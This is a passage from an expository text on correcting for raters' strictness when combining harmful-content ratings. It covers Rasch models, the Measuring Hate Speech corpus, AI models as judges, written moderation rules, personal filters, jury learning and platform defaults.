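An item's average score can depend heavily on who rated it. If each rater's scores differ from the group's by a steady amount, a platform can estimate that difference and remove it before combining the scores.

In the five-rater example, the strictest rater scores every item 3.2 points above the group's mean, and the most lenient scores every item 3.8 points below it. For the item at 5.1, they enter 8.1 and 1.1. Once the platform removes each rater's shift, all five scores become 4.9. As long as the shifts are steady, any panel drawn from the five now gives the item the average score that all five would have given it.

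To estimate the shifts, the platform needs raters who have judged some of the same items. It can compare two raters who share no items through another rater who shares items with both. If one rater scores 2 points above a second, and the second scores 1 point above a third, the first is about 3 points stricter than the third.

Even rough estimates help. Suppose a rater's scores also vary by about 2 points from item to item. After 25 shared items, the platform can estimate that rater's shift to within about 0.4 points, which is small compared with the five raters' typical shift of 2.3 points. For a random panel of four, correction would reduce the error due to who is on the panel from about 1.2 points to 0.2.

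Comparing raters with one another can't show whether the whole pool is too strict, because the differences between them stay the same if everyone scores a point higher. Analysts usually set the average shift to zero, which makes the average rater the standard.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Real rating scales have a handful of ordered answers, and several questions may ask about the same item. The many-facet Rasch model extends the idea of a steady shift to such data. John Linacre developed it in the late 1980s for performances that judges score, and Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, applied it to hate speech. The "facets" are the things that affect an answer, here the comment, the question and the rater:

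log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next milder answer, k − 1. Four terms determine it:

- θ is the comment's position on the scale of hate speech, which is its severity.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. Raters say that a comment is disrespectful much sooner than that it calls for genocide, so the genocide question has a higher δ.
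- α is the rater's shift. A higher α makes the more hateful answer less likely on every question.
- τ_k is the extra step needed to reach answer k, such as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". A yes-or-no question has only one step, so its τ is 0.

The hate speech papers call α the rater's "severity", and a rater with high "severity" flags less. The word comes from exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks, but a rater who gives low marks on a scale of hatefulness is lenient. Some papers reverse the direction. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), which uses a related Rasch model, a higher value means the rater finds more hate.

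Kennedy and colleagues illustrate their data with a comment that scores 1.92 and four raters whose α runs from −0.5 to 1.2. Asking whether the comment is hate speech has a difficulty of 0.86. For the strictest rater (α = −0.5), the log-odds of a yes are 1.92 − 0.86 + 0.5 = 1.56, which gives odds of about 4.8 to 1, or a probability of 83%. The table also gives the probabilities for whether the comment calls for violence, which has a difficulty of 2.22. It treats both as yes-or-no questions.

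| Rater's α | "Hate speech" | "Calls for violence" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (strictest) | 83% | 55% |
| −0.1 | 76% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 23% |
| 1.2 (most lenient) | 47% | 18% |

The model corrects for strictness by estimating each comment's score from both its raters' answers and their α values. Suppose two comments each get a yes on hate speech from half of their raters. If the first comment's raters all have an α of −0.5, its score is 0.86 − 0.5 = 0.36. If the second comment's raters all have an α of 1.2, its score is 0.86 + 1.2 = 2.06. A vote count would rank the two comments equally, but the model's scores differ by 1.7 logits. Each logit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7. In the part of Kennedy and colleagues' data that *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyzed, the comments' scores have a standard deviation of 2.31 logits, so a gap of 1.7 is substantial.

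For a yes-or-no question, this is the model of vague thresholds from the first section, with the blur w set to 1 for everyone. A rater's threshold, the score at which they say yes half the time, is δ + α. A lenient rater's thresholds are higher than a strict rater's by the same amount on every question.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues ran the largest test of this approach on harmful speech. Their Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 annotators rated on ten questions. The questions range from general sentiment and respect, through insult, humiliation and dehumanization, to violence and genocide. One is whether the comment is hate speech.

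Each annotator received 26 comments. Twenty came from the main collection, where each comment went to about four people, and six came from a small reference set that hundreds of people rated. Chains of shared comments linked all the annotators, so their strictness could be compared even though most pairs had few comments in common.

The estimated difficulties rose from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, roughly the order that Kennedy and colleagues had predicted. They argue that such data should be judged by whether each rater is consistent, not by whether raters agree, because a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers to the same comment.

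They also checked how well a simple vote could replace the corrected score. The share of raters who called a comment hate speech correlated at 0.60 with its score, so it explained only 36% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation comes from the small panels and the nine other questions that feed into the score, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction for strictness contributed.

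The corrected scores can be predicted from the text. A language model that Kennedy and colleagues trained to predict them reached a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective, which were designed for a different scale.

Kennedy and colleagues dropped 31.6% of the annotators before the final analysis, for reasons such as skipping questions, answering erratically, rarely noticing that a comment was about a group, or having an extreme estimated strictness. They therefore corrected for moderately strict and lenient annotators but left out some of the strictest and most lenient, whose answers a correction would have changed most.

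### Language models as strict and lenient raters

AI models now do much of the rating, and they differ in strictness too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the corpus's ten questions to nine language models and first fitted the Rasch model using only the language models' answers on 5,990 comments. The resulting scores ranked the comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.916).

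Sachdeva and Boudol then kept the human scores for comments and questions fixed and estimated only how strict each model was. All nine models were stricter than the median human rater. The strictest, Llama 3.3 70B, and the most lenient, GPT-5.4, were about one logit apart, which means that when both rate the same comment on the same question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers are almost three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more lenient (a correlation of 0.52).

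Rank statistics can easily hide such gaps. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. These two judges had correlations of 0.50 and 0.53, so choosing between them by correlation would have missed a difference of 219 points.

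Trained human raters differ much less in strictness than the AI judges do. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages on the same essays spanned 15% to 33% of the scale.

A judge's strictness can change how many failures developers find in a safety test. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three AI models judge 3,000 AI messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. The next table shows how often each judge scored a relevant message as a failure. "Boundaries" covers whether the AI avoided encouraging emotional dependence.

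| Judge | Average overall score (0–5) | Crisis handling | Boundaries | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.67 | 30.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.05 | 26.7% | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.56 | 9.7% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

The judges mostly agreed on which messages involved a crisis (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80). They disagreed about how good a response had to be, and Claude found failures about three times as often as Gemini did. Keeman and Keeman, who propose their own judge as an alternative, compared all three judges with one psychologist. Gemini scored crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, and Claude scored it 0.40 points lower. The comparison used only about 11 messages and one person's standard, so it is weak evidence about which judge draws the line in the right place.

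### Anchoring vignettes

The other ways to correct for strictness don't need a full statistical model. With anchoring vignettes, a method from survey research, everyone rates the same few fixed cases as well as their own items. Analysts then interpret each person's other scores relative to their scores on the fixed cases.

In the earlier table of five made-up messages, rater A gave the petty insult a 5 and the slur an 8, and rater B gave them a 3 and a 6. Suppose these two messages are the vignettes, and a new message gets a 6 from A and a 4 from B. Both raters placed it a third of the way from the insult to the slur, so they agree after correction.

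Vignettes can also show when a correction would be a mistake. With the death threat as a third vignette, rater C scores it below the slur while A and B score it above, so no shift in C's scores can make C's ranking match theirs.

The method assumes that raters use the scale the same way for vignettes as for real items, and that they all agree on how severe each vignette is. If A thinks petty insults are more harmful than B thinks they are, the method treats this real disagreement as a difference in how they use the scale and removes it.

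Unlike comparisons between raters, vignettes with agreed scores can also show that an entire pool is too strict or too lenient by that agreed standard. Sunkavalli tried this on the AI judges, using essays that people had already scored. Without correction, the judges' typical error on other essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average gap on 10 anchor essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 anchor essays reduced it to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements over particular essays, which can't be removed by shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount.

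### Best-worst scaling

Platforms can also avoid the problem of shifts by asking for comparisons instead of scores. Jigsaw did this with pairs of comments. Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question by showing a rater several items, usually four, and asking which is the most harmful and which is the least.

Suppose the four are a sarcastic remark, a petty insult, a slur and a death threat. A and B both choose the threat as most harmful and the remark as least harmful, even though A's scores are always two points higher than B's. These two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs, all except the insult and the slur. Each item appears in several such sets. Its score is the share of times raters choose it as most harmful minus the share they choose it as least harmful, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

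Pairwise comparisons remove differences in strictness without estimating them, but Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, points out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. For 150 items there are 11,175 pairs, compared with 150 scores from each rater, though a statistical model can fill in most of the pairs. Raban also notes that scores can show how far apart two items are, which a single comparison can't.

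The more serious limit for moderation is that the results depend on the other messages in the set. A rater who sees four harmless messages still has to call one of them the most harmful. If a platform used best-worst scaling on a day's comments, some would rank as the most harmful even if none were harmful.

### Matching personal rating scales

Raters can differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in their average score. Raban gives the example of two people who both rate a film 9. The first usually gives scores from 3 to 7, so the 9 is exceptional praise. The second gives half of all films a 9 and the rest a 10, so the 9 puts the film in the bottom half.

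Raban's method converts every rater's scores to a common scale. To build that scale, it sorts each rater's scores from lowest to highest and averages across raters at each rank. A's scores for the five messages are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10, and B's are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 8, so the common scale is 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. This scale is a Wasserstein barycenter, the set of scores with the smallest total squared distance from the raters' own sets.

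The method then replaces each score with the value at the same rank on the common scale. A's 10 and B's 8 are each rater's highest score, so both become 9. Next, the method averages the converted scores for each item. If raters disagree about the order of the items, these averages bunch together, so a last step spreads them over the common scale again without changing their order.

In this example the death threat gets a 9, which is also the plain mean of 10 and 8. Raban proves that the correction always gives the plain mean when every rater rates every item and they all order the items alike, so with complete data it changes nothing if raters disagree only about where to draw the line. It can make a difference when raters have judged different items or disagree about their order. If they disagree about the order, Raban shows that the plain average may not converge on the items' true quality,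 however many raters take part. True quality here means a consensus among raters, so the proof doesn't show that the consensus is right.

Matching scales also requires raters to have seen similar mixes of items. If one moderator handles only threats and another only complaints about spelling, the method would give the worst spelling complaint the same score as the worst threat. Assigning items at random prevents this. But if a rater sees the same items as everyone else and sincerely finds all of them mild, the method would still stretch that person's scores, perhaps between 0 and 2, over the full common scale.

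### When the shift isn't steady

All these corrections work best if a rater is stricter than others by the same amount, or at least in the same way, on every item. The studies of AI raters give strong evidence against this assumption. In the table of psychological-safety judges, Claude found more failures than GPT-5.4 mini in crisis handling and advice, but fewer in boundaries. A correction that made the two agree on crisis handling would push them further apart on boundaries. Gemini also scored messages from Google's own model about a point more generously than the other judges did, so shifting all its scores by the same amount would still leave it favoring those messages.

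Sachdeva and Boudol tested for such differences by estimating how far each model's strictness on each of the ten questions departed from its general level. Of the 90 departures, 30 were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their general level predicted, but most were less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. One comment used swear words to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people said that it dehumanized its target, compared with 22% of the AI raters.

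Strictness also varied with the group a comment was about. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and group, strictness differed significantly from the model's general level. Every model was stricter than usual about comments on Muslims, and most were more lenient about comments on gay people. The order of the questions also affected some models' strictness. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the question about genocide first and the one about sentiment last, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by almost half.

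Human raters show a similar pattern. Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators in the hate speech corpus rate comments about their own groups differently. Suppose that a rater is 2 points stricter than average on such comments and average on everything else, and that these make up a fifth of all comments. Averaged over all comments, the rater's estimated shift is 0.4 points. The platform then corrects the ratings of comments about the rater's group by 1.6 points too little and lowers all the others by 0.4 points when they needed no correction.

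For AI judges, the shift can also change from one version to the next. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched between those versions would have seen its students' scores drop sharply even if their writing hadn't changed. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably, so a platform that uses AI raters can check for such changes with a small sample.

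More flexible models can account for some of these differences. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, criticize the standard model for assuming that all raters are equally consistent and that their strictness stays constant. Their version lets strictness vary by question and by the person or thing being judged, and lets a rating depend on what the rater judged just before. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* takes a simpler approach, fitting a separate model for comments about each of eight social groups.

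Estimating a separate strictness shift for each group requires more data. An annotator who rated 26 comments has seen about three for each of eight groups, too few to estimate eight separate shifts reliably. A flexible model can also correct too much. If it is allowed to adjust a rater's strictness for every kind of comment, it can treat a disagreement about what makes a comment hateful as a set of biases.

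### Raters with a different idea of harm

The Rasch model places every comment on a single scale. The corpus partly supports this, because answers to all ten questions rise together, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.93. These correlations show that the questions are related, but not that different raters would put the comments in the same order.

Raters A and C in the table of five messages rank the messages in different orders. C's average is one point below A's, so the platform might correct for strictness by adding a point to each of C's scores. This shrinks the gap between the two raters on the death threat from 5 points to 4, but it widens their gap on the friendly message full of swearing from 5 to 6, and they still disagree about which of these messages is worse.

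Rasch analysis includes a check for such raters, which measures how much their answers depart from what the model predicts. A high value means the answers look more random than predicted. Kennedy and colleagues used this check to find careless workers and excluded those with very high or very low values. Some careless people answer at random, and removing them improves the scores. But a careful annotator with a different idea of hate would also depart from the model's predictions, and could fail the same check.

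This follows from a principle of the Rasch tradition. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that its analysts keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the idea they are measuring. Dropping an examiner who doesn't fit makes sense for an exam, but in a dispute over what counts as hate, dropping raters who don't fit can remove a minority and make the group look more unanimous than it was. Platforms can reduce this risk by comparing raters' rankings, or using Mishra and colleagues' measures, before deciding whom to exclude. They can also ask raters they suspect of carelessness to judge the same items again, since someone with a consistent but unusual standard will mostly repeat their answers.

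### What a correction takes out

Kennedy and colleagues call a rater's shift "survey interpretation bias", as does UC Berkeley D-Lab, which hosts the data. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) connects the adjustment with "data perspectivism", the view that datasets should represent annotators' differing perspectives. Under either description, the model estimates one number per rater, which combines the rater's response habits with any real difference in what they consider harmful or are willing to tolerate.

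The corpus reduces this problem because most of its questions are about what a comment does, such as whether it insults a group or calls for violence, and none is about whether a platform should remove it. A rater's tolerance affects answers to "is this humiliating?" less than answers to "is this acceptable?". Correcting for strictness would be much harder to defend for answers about removal, because the differences in strictness may be what the platform wanted to learn.

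Each rater's estimated shift can also be kept and used for prediction. Kennedy and colleagues gave some of their language models each rater's α along with the text, so that the models could learn how raters of different strictness answer. A platform could use such a model to predict how a strict or a lenient rater would judge a new comment.

### The corrected score still needs a cut-off

Corrected scores can be used to rank comments and measure how far apart they are, but not to determine where harm begins. Kennedy and colleagues consider this a strength, because a platform can set several cut-offs on one scale and respond differently at each.

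Errors near the cut-off can remain common even after a good correction. Sunkavalli compared judges' decisions with people's at an essay pass mark of 600. The harshest of the cheaper judges, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Total errors fell from 57% to 26%, but the judge now often passed weak essays, which it had almost never done before. In moderation, a similar correction to a strict rater would reduce wrong removals and let more harmful comments through.

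The platform can choose its cut-off using the thresholds that the model has estimated. On the hate speech question, a platform that wants to follow the average threshold would act at 0.86. The four raters in the example have thresholds of 0.36, 0.76, 1.76 and 2.06. A platform that wants to follow the strictest of them would act at 0.36, and one that waits for all four to agree would act at 2.06. Both could use the same corrected scores. Correction stops the cut-off from moving with each panel, but the platform still has to choose whether to base it on the mean, the strictest rater or a quantile.

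## Setting the threshold without combining raters: written rules and personal settings

All the methods so far derive the threshold from raters' scores or flags. A platform can instead write the threshold down and ask raters only to apply it, or it can let each reader or community choose their own.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of labelling data. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, so the labels work like survey responses. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

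What a split vote means depends on whether the platform asked raters for their opinions or asked them to apply a written rule. Suppose two of five raters flag a petty insult. If they were giving opinions, the two may have lower thresholds than the other three. If they were applying a rule, either someone made a mistake or the rule doesn't settle the case, and the platform can correct the mistake or rewrite the rule.

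Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Use your own judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
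| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines made annotators agree much more, but the short definition had no effect on agreement. Annotators who had only the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinions, which suggests that the definition group relied on their own views too. The labels in a dataset whose raters worked from a one-line definition may therefore mostly reflect the raters' personal thresholds, even if its creators meant them to apply a rule.

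Detailed guidelines are hard to write and hard to follow. Röttger and colleagues mention the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Few people could remember all of that while judging a comment.

### Detailed definitions applied by AI models

AI models can reread a long rule for every item. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, a Cisco study published in May 2026, Berlin and Swanda wrote a long definition, which they call a constitution, for each category of harm in conversations with AI systems. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior, such as a threat or a sustained campaign. Much of the rest covers exceptions, borderline cases and worked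 examples.

AI did most of the drafting. Models from different companies applied each draft to real conversations, and an AI tool traced their disagreements to particular passages and proposed changes. A person then accepted, edited or rejected each change.

Berlin and Swanda tested the constitutions for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. They took 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Six AI models labelled each conversation twice, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the full constitution. Each time, the models labelled intent (whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm) and content (whether harmful material appeared) separately. The table shows the number of disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations, weighted to reflect how rare harm is in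 ordinary use.

| Label | Paragraph | Constitution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57 times |
| Harassment, content | 42.2 | 1.1 | 38 times |
| Nonviolent crime, intent | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 times |
| Nonviolent crime, content | 6.8 | 0.7 | 9.7 times |
| Hate speech, intent | 2.9 | 0.6 | 4.8 times |
| Hate speech, content | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 times |

The 57-fold reduction is the best result in the study. For hate speech content, the same two models' disagreements only about halved.

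Some of the improvement may come from where the constitution draws the line rather than how clearly it describes that line. The harassment constitution excludes hostility toward the AI and fiction without a real target, and it allows a flag only when all the required elements are unambiguously present. Models that rarely flag anything also rarely disagree, so a stricter threshold can reduce disagreement even if the definition is no clearer.

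Models can also agree on a line that people would reject. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. When Berlin and Swanda tried it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it missed 26 harassment requests, or 65% of the total. Of those 26, 17 asked for made-up defamatory claims about named politicians. Four human annotators had unanimously called 23 of the 26 harassment. Models could have agreed perfectly when applying this version and still missed all 23. A later version still missed 48% of the harassment.

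On nonviolent crime, the choice of definition affected the labels more than the choice of model. When GPT-5.4 applied different definitions to the same 392 HarmBench requests, any two definitions led to different labels for 21% to 59% of them. When three leading models applied the constitution, they disagreed on only 8%.

Three people who used the same constitution failed to agree on 30% of items, and some of the disagreement seems to have been with the rule itself. The constitution counts piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag a question about how to download a copyrighted film for free. There were about 100 similar cases. Berlin and Swanda rightly treat this as a failure to follow instructions, but it may also show that the rule draws the line at a lower severity than most of the annotators would. If a platform replaces them with models that follow the rule more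 faithfully, it gets more consistent labels but loses this evidence of where the annotators would draw the line.

Even 300 lines of written rules did not completely remove disagreement over the threshold. Each constitution has a "conservatism" setting for how readily to flag doubtful cases, and models interpreted settings such as "high" and "moderate" differently. The three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the WildChat conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements by hand and found that in most of them, each model had relied on a different passage of the same constitution. A person could choose between them only by deciding for themselves how suspicious to be of the user.

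### The Rabat test and Microsoft's severity scale

Other written thresholds leave different decisions to the person who applies them. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in 2012, addresses the question of when inciting hatred should be a crime. It asks courts to consider six things:

- the social and political context
- the speaker's position or status
- whether the speaker intended to incite an audience against a group
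- the content and form of the speech
- how widely it spread
- how likely it was to cause harm, and how soon

Some of these have a minimum. Negligence or recklessness isn't enough for intent, and there must be a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group, but the plan doesn't put a number on that probability. Two judges could agree about what a politician said and meant, and still disagree about whether an attack was reasonably probable. The plan also distinguishes criminal speech from speech that may justify a civil or administrative penalty, and from speech that deserves no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. Judges have to decide where each level begins.

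Leaving so much to judgment makes sense because the same words may be dangerous during a riot and have little effect a year later, and no list of examples could cover every situation. But the test is poorly suited to ordinary annotation, because a rater who sees only the text of a comment usually can't tell who wrote it, how far it spread or what was happening at the time.

Microsoft takes almost the opposite approach in Azure AI Content Safety, a service that automatically rates text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its full scale runs from 0 to 7, with a written description and an example for each level. For hate, the example at level 2 is "I hate you", at level 4 it is "All [identity group] are ugly", and at level 6 it is a call to send a group to the gas chambers. A classifier assigns the level, and the customer's only decision is the level at which to act.

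The customer also has to accept Microsoft's ranking. On the self-harm scale, the level 2 example is a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes, and the level 3 example is someone who has had thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. A customer who blocked everything from level 2 upward would also block the request for help.

The available levels also limit the choice of threshold. Microsoft offers a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, the only one for images, which merges each odd level with the one below. On the full text scale, denying the number of victims of a real atrocity is at level 5, one above the insult about a group being ugly. On the shorter scale both are at level 4, so a customer can't act on the denial and leave up the insult.

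| Written threshold | What it settles | What it leaves to the person applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Rabat test | Which factors matter, and minimums for some | How to judge each factor, and whether the speech is severe enough |
| Azure levels | How to rank content by severity | The level at which to act |
| Berlin and Swanda's constitutions | Required elements, exceptions and many borderline cases | How readily to flag doubtful cases |

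### Who writes the rule

A written rule moves the dispute about thresholds from the raters to the people who write the rule. Berlin and Swanda created each constitution by merging a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and the instructions for an AI classifier. These documents contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated each contradiction and recorded a ruling, which gave its members far more influence over the threshold than any rater has in a vote.

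Defenders of written rules can reply that someone is at least responsible for the decision. Under majority vote, the line depends on who is in the rater pool, and nobody has to justify it. Röttger and colleagues argue that people can read a written rule, challenge it and hold its author to account. They also warn that the author may ignore minority views unless marginalized people help write the rule.

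This reply works only if people can see the rule. Berlin and Swanda did not publish their constitutions, because the detailed examples of harmful behavior could help people misuse AI systems. A platform with the same worry could publish its rulings and withhold the most dangerous examples.

The author can also ask a wide range of people for their opinions before writing the rule. To combine those opinions, the author would still have to choose between the mean, the median and the strictest rater. But the author would make that choice once, openly, and raters would apply the result.

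### Letting each reader choose

Even a good rule imposes one threshold on everyone. Personal settings let readers choose their own, so one can hide petty insults while another still sees them.

Kumar and colleagues used their toxicity survey to estimate how much personal cut-offs on Perspective's scores could improve predictions of which comments participants wanted to see. The single cut-off that did best on their measure matched 37% of participants' answers. Giving each participant their own cut-off raised the average to 68%, which they report as an 86% improvement. Accuracy improved for 71.5% of participants.

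These figures probably overstate the benefit. The single cut-off was between 0.18 and 0.49, low enough to hide most of the comments, and people wanted to see about 65% of the comments it hid. By this calculation, a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 60% of the time, so most of the apparent gain comes from comparing personal cut-offs with a very poor alternative. Kumar and colleagues also fitted each personal cut-off to the roughly 20 comments that person had rated, and describe no test on new comments. With so few ratings, a cut-off can fit well by chance.

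Separate cut-offs for demographic groups helped much less. Accuracy rose by 20.6% with a cut-off for each age group and not at all with one for each political group. Group cut-offs are based on many more ratings, so they are less likely to fit well by chance, which may explain part of the difference. The difference also suggests that people within a group have very different thresholds.

Personal cut-offs also can't fix a ranking the reader disagrees with. For 21.6% of participants, the best cut-off was 0, which hides everything. Some may have disliked nearly every comment. Others may have objected to comments that Perspective scored low, which no cut-off could hide without also hiding every comment scored higher.

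Readers can choose their own cut-offs, but the platform still has to combine raters' scores to place each comment on the scale and tell readers what each setting means. Jhaver et al. (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed 24 people who tried several kinds of personal filter, including a slider for how toxic a comment had to be before it disappeared. They took the comments from Kumar and colleagues' data, kept only those whose five ratings were within a point of one another, and sorted them by average rating. A platform would have to place the disputed comments on its slider too.

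### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever runs a classifier choose whose judgments count. The operator fills 12 jury seats by specifying the jurors' characteristics, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors. An AI model trained on Kumar and colleagues' data predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The system then randomly draws 100 juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as its verdict.

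The operator can move the threshold by changing who is on the jury. Suppose strict jurors have a threshold of 4 and lenient jurors have a threshold of 6, and their scores reflect their strictness as in the earlier averaging example. With six jurors of each kind, the average puts the line at 5. If the operator replaces three of the lenient jurors with strict ones, the line falls to 4.5. Jury learning still combines raters, but the operator has to decide openly who they are. The operator can also give some seats to the people a comment is about, for example by adding women to the jury for comments about women's rights.

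The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. If replacing one juror would reverse it, the decision depends heavily on who is judging.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90 points, and a version of the jury model that used only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling individual annotators, which fits the weak results for group cut-offs.

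Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analyzed 16 of them. On average, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the original annotators, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Some of the changes may have come from using a different model rather than from the juries' makeup, since even a jury with the same makeup as the original annotators might not have matched the standard classifier exactly.

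Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who chooses racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position on harmful speech and then escape blame for the results. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would make the operator accountable much as the author of a written rule is.

### Sliders, categories and places

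Recent studies suggest that many people want more from personal moderation than a single threshold. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (*Ignorance is not Bliss*, 2025) showed 23 disabled social media users several designs for filtering ableist comments. Most preferred choosing which types of comment to hide, such as accusations of faking a disability, to setting a slider for how intense the ableism could be. One participant found patronizing comments more draining than open hate speech, because hateful people can be blocked. A slider from mild to severe would hide the hate speech before the patronizing comments, the reverse of what this person needed.

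The same person may also want different settings in different places. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 activists in Germany, all of whom had experienced hate speech online, in three rounds about how they would filter it on Instagram. The activists most wanted controls over conversations, such as comment sections, and over feeds that an algorithm fills. They tended to want to specify the filters for conversations themselves, but wanted more automation for feeds. Everywhere, they wanted to check what the filter had hidden and undo its decisions. Because these activists face unusual amounts of abuse, their answers may not show what most users want.

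Communities can set thresholds too. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), moderators adjusted the toxicity threshold of a tool for reviewing discussions to suit their community's norms. One moderator had to change it repeatedly before finding the right level. People may know which comments they would accept but not which number to choose, so choosing is easier when the platform shows examples of what each setting would hide.

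### Harm to other people

A personal filter hides a comment only from the person who set it. If someone posts a woman's home address, hiding the post from her doesn't make her safer. Some of Heung and colleagues' participants wanted their filters to apply to everyone, because other people could still read and respond to the abuse. A filter could also put its user in danger by hiding a death threat.

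When participants in Kumar and colleagues' study didn't want to see a comment, they usually wanted it removed for everyone too, so a personal filter alone would not fully satisfy them.

Supporters of personal settings can answer that platforms could use them alongside written rules. A written rule could require the removal of threats, private addresses and other posts that endanger people no matter who reads them, and readers could set their own thresholds for material that mainly harms the people who read it. Luther and colleagues, who favor personal moderation, accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, should be removed for everyone.

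That division is harder to make for hate speech. A person can hide an insult about their disability, but other readers may still conclude from it that such insults are acceptable. Personal settings can't resolve whether that indirect harm justifies removing the comment for everyone, which is another dispute about thresholds.

### The default

Every platform also needs a default setting for people who haven't chosen one. Even Bluesky, a social network that gives its users unusual control, has to set defaults. Its own moderation service labels posts as, for example, sexual, rude or intolerant, and by default each label hides the post, shows a warning or leaves the post visible. This service applies to every new account, though users can change what each label does (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*). Users can also subscribe to independent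 moderation services alongside the official one (*Open Platform Field Experiments*, 2026).

Bluesky makes some decisions for its users. It runs extra services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national laws, and people who connect from those countries can't change their settings. Personal settings also work only on labelled posts, and Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had labelled less than a quarter of the harmful posts in a random sample.

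Anyone who never opens the settings gets Bluesky's threshold. The same problem arises for an AI model with many users, because it has to respond somehow to those who have expressed no preference. A poor default does less damage to people who change it, but others may not know the setting exists or may not want to spend time on it.

A platform could take its default from a written rule, or from the median of the settings that users have chosen. Exaggerated settings would move the median little, but it would leave out everyone who never chose a setting, and those are the people the default applies to.

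## Whether severity scores from different people can be compared

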